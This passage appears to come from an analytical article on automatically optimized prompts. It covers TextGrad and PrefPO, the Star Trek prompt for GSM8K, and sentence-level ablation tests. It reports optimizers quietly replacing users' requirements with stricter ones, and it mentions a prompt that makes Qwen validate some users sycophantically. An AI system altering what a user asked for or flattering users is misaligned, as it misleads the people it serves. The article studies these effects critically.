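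TextGrad's prompts were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals and PrefPO's were 4.7 times as long, but the results were nearly the same. GPT-4o met every requirement in all 20 attempts for 84.5% of the requests with TextGrad's prompts and 82.4% with PrefPO's.

One request was for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, ending with a fixed question. TextGrad's version of the prompt has 4,002 characters, bans apostrophes and accented letters, and tells the model to confirm that the last character has ASCII code 63, a question mark. PrefPO's version has 350 characters, and both versions passed every time. Most of the longer prompt was therefore unnecessary for the task, though some of its rules may have changed the poem.

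Some prompts also replaced the user's requirements with safer ones. For example, a request for "at least 50" sentences became a demand for exactly 65. A judge model flagged such changes in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized requests, so the true rates may be lower. No human checked the flags.

The demand for 65 sentences may reliably indicate what the model will write, but the user never asked for that number, so it is a poor guide to the task. Anyone who reads an optimized prompt to find out what its owner wanted could mistake such a demand for part of the task.

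### Star Trek and arithmetic

In the cases so far, at least some of the text had a sensible link to the behavior. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) reports prompts with no such link. Three open models optimized their own prompts for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using 50 problems, Llama 2 70B wrote a system message that asked it to "plot a course through this turbulence" and find the source of an anomaly, and its answer was to begin with "Captain's Log, Stardate". Battle and Gollapudi suggest that an affinity for Star Trek can improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

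The scores give little evidence that the Star Trek prompt helps the model solve problems. With the prompt, the model solved 66% of the problems used for optimization but only 52% of 50 new problems. With no system message, it solved 60% of the new problems. The difference between 52% and 60% is only four problems, but the prompt showed no gain on new problems. It may have helped on the optimization problems, where a handwritten message that had done well elsewhere scored only 44%. But the optimizer had selected the Star Trek prompt for its score on those same problems.

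The system message found for Mistral 7B using 100 problems is even harder to take literally. It tells the model to output "even" if the sum of two numbers is even, and "odd" otherwise. Following it would give a score of zero, since the answers are numbers. Yet the model scored 39% on new problems, compared with 35% without a system message. It presumably learned what to do from the solved problems in the prompt and largely ignored the rule. Llama 2 13B's message tells it to solve 2x + 3 = 7. The model scored 46% on other problems with this message and 47% without it.

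These models date from 2023. A newer model that follows its system message more closely might do badly with the same text, because it would carry out the instructions in that text.

### Testing each sentence

A reader can guess which sentences in a prompt matter, but has to change them to find out. The most informative approach is to try deleting each sentence, paraphrasing it, and reversing its meaning, then compare the results. The table gives the expected outcomes in simple cases.

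| Edit | The model follows the sentence | The model reacts to certain words | The sentence has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | No change |
| Paraphrase it in new words | Effect stays | Effect weakens or disappears | No change |
| Reverse it, keeping most words | Behavior reverses | Effect mostly stays | No change |

Deletion alone can't separate the first two explanations. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) reports a test of this kind on whole sections of optimized prompts. Restoring the original task description lowered scores by an average of 10 points over five datasets, and by 28 points on GSM8K. The gain depended on the new description, but it could have come from the description's meaning or from some of its words.

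A strong test of the sycophancy prompt would be to swap the two types of user, so that the text tells Qwen to validate skeptics and correct the people who trust it. If Qwen follows the text, its behavior should swap too. If it is reacting mainly to the jargon and enthusiastic tone, it might agree with both groups. Swapping "even" and "odd" in Mistral's message should make no difference if the model ignores the rule.

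When several sentences in a prompt give the same instruction, they need to be reversed together. One of the Hinted MMLU prompts states its rule about copying an earlier answer in ordinary prose and again in a few lines of code, so reversing only one would create a contradiction. If reversing an instruction doesn't reverse the model's behavior, the result can also be ambiguous, because the model may understand the new instruction but refuse it, or follow the user instead.

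Testing three edits to each of 30 sentences on 100 questions takes 9,000 runs of the model. That is feasible, since Biddulph and Carroll's shortening procedure could already try 100 versions of a prompt on 100 examples each. But with 90 comparisons, four or five would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no sentence mattered, so the sentences that seem important need another test on new questions.
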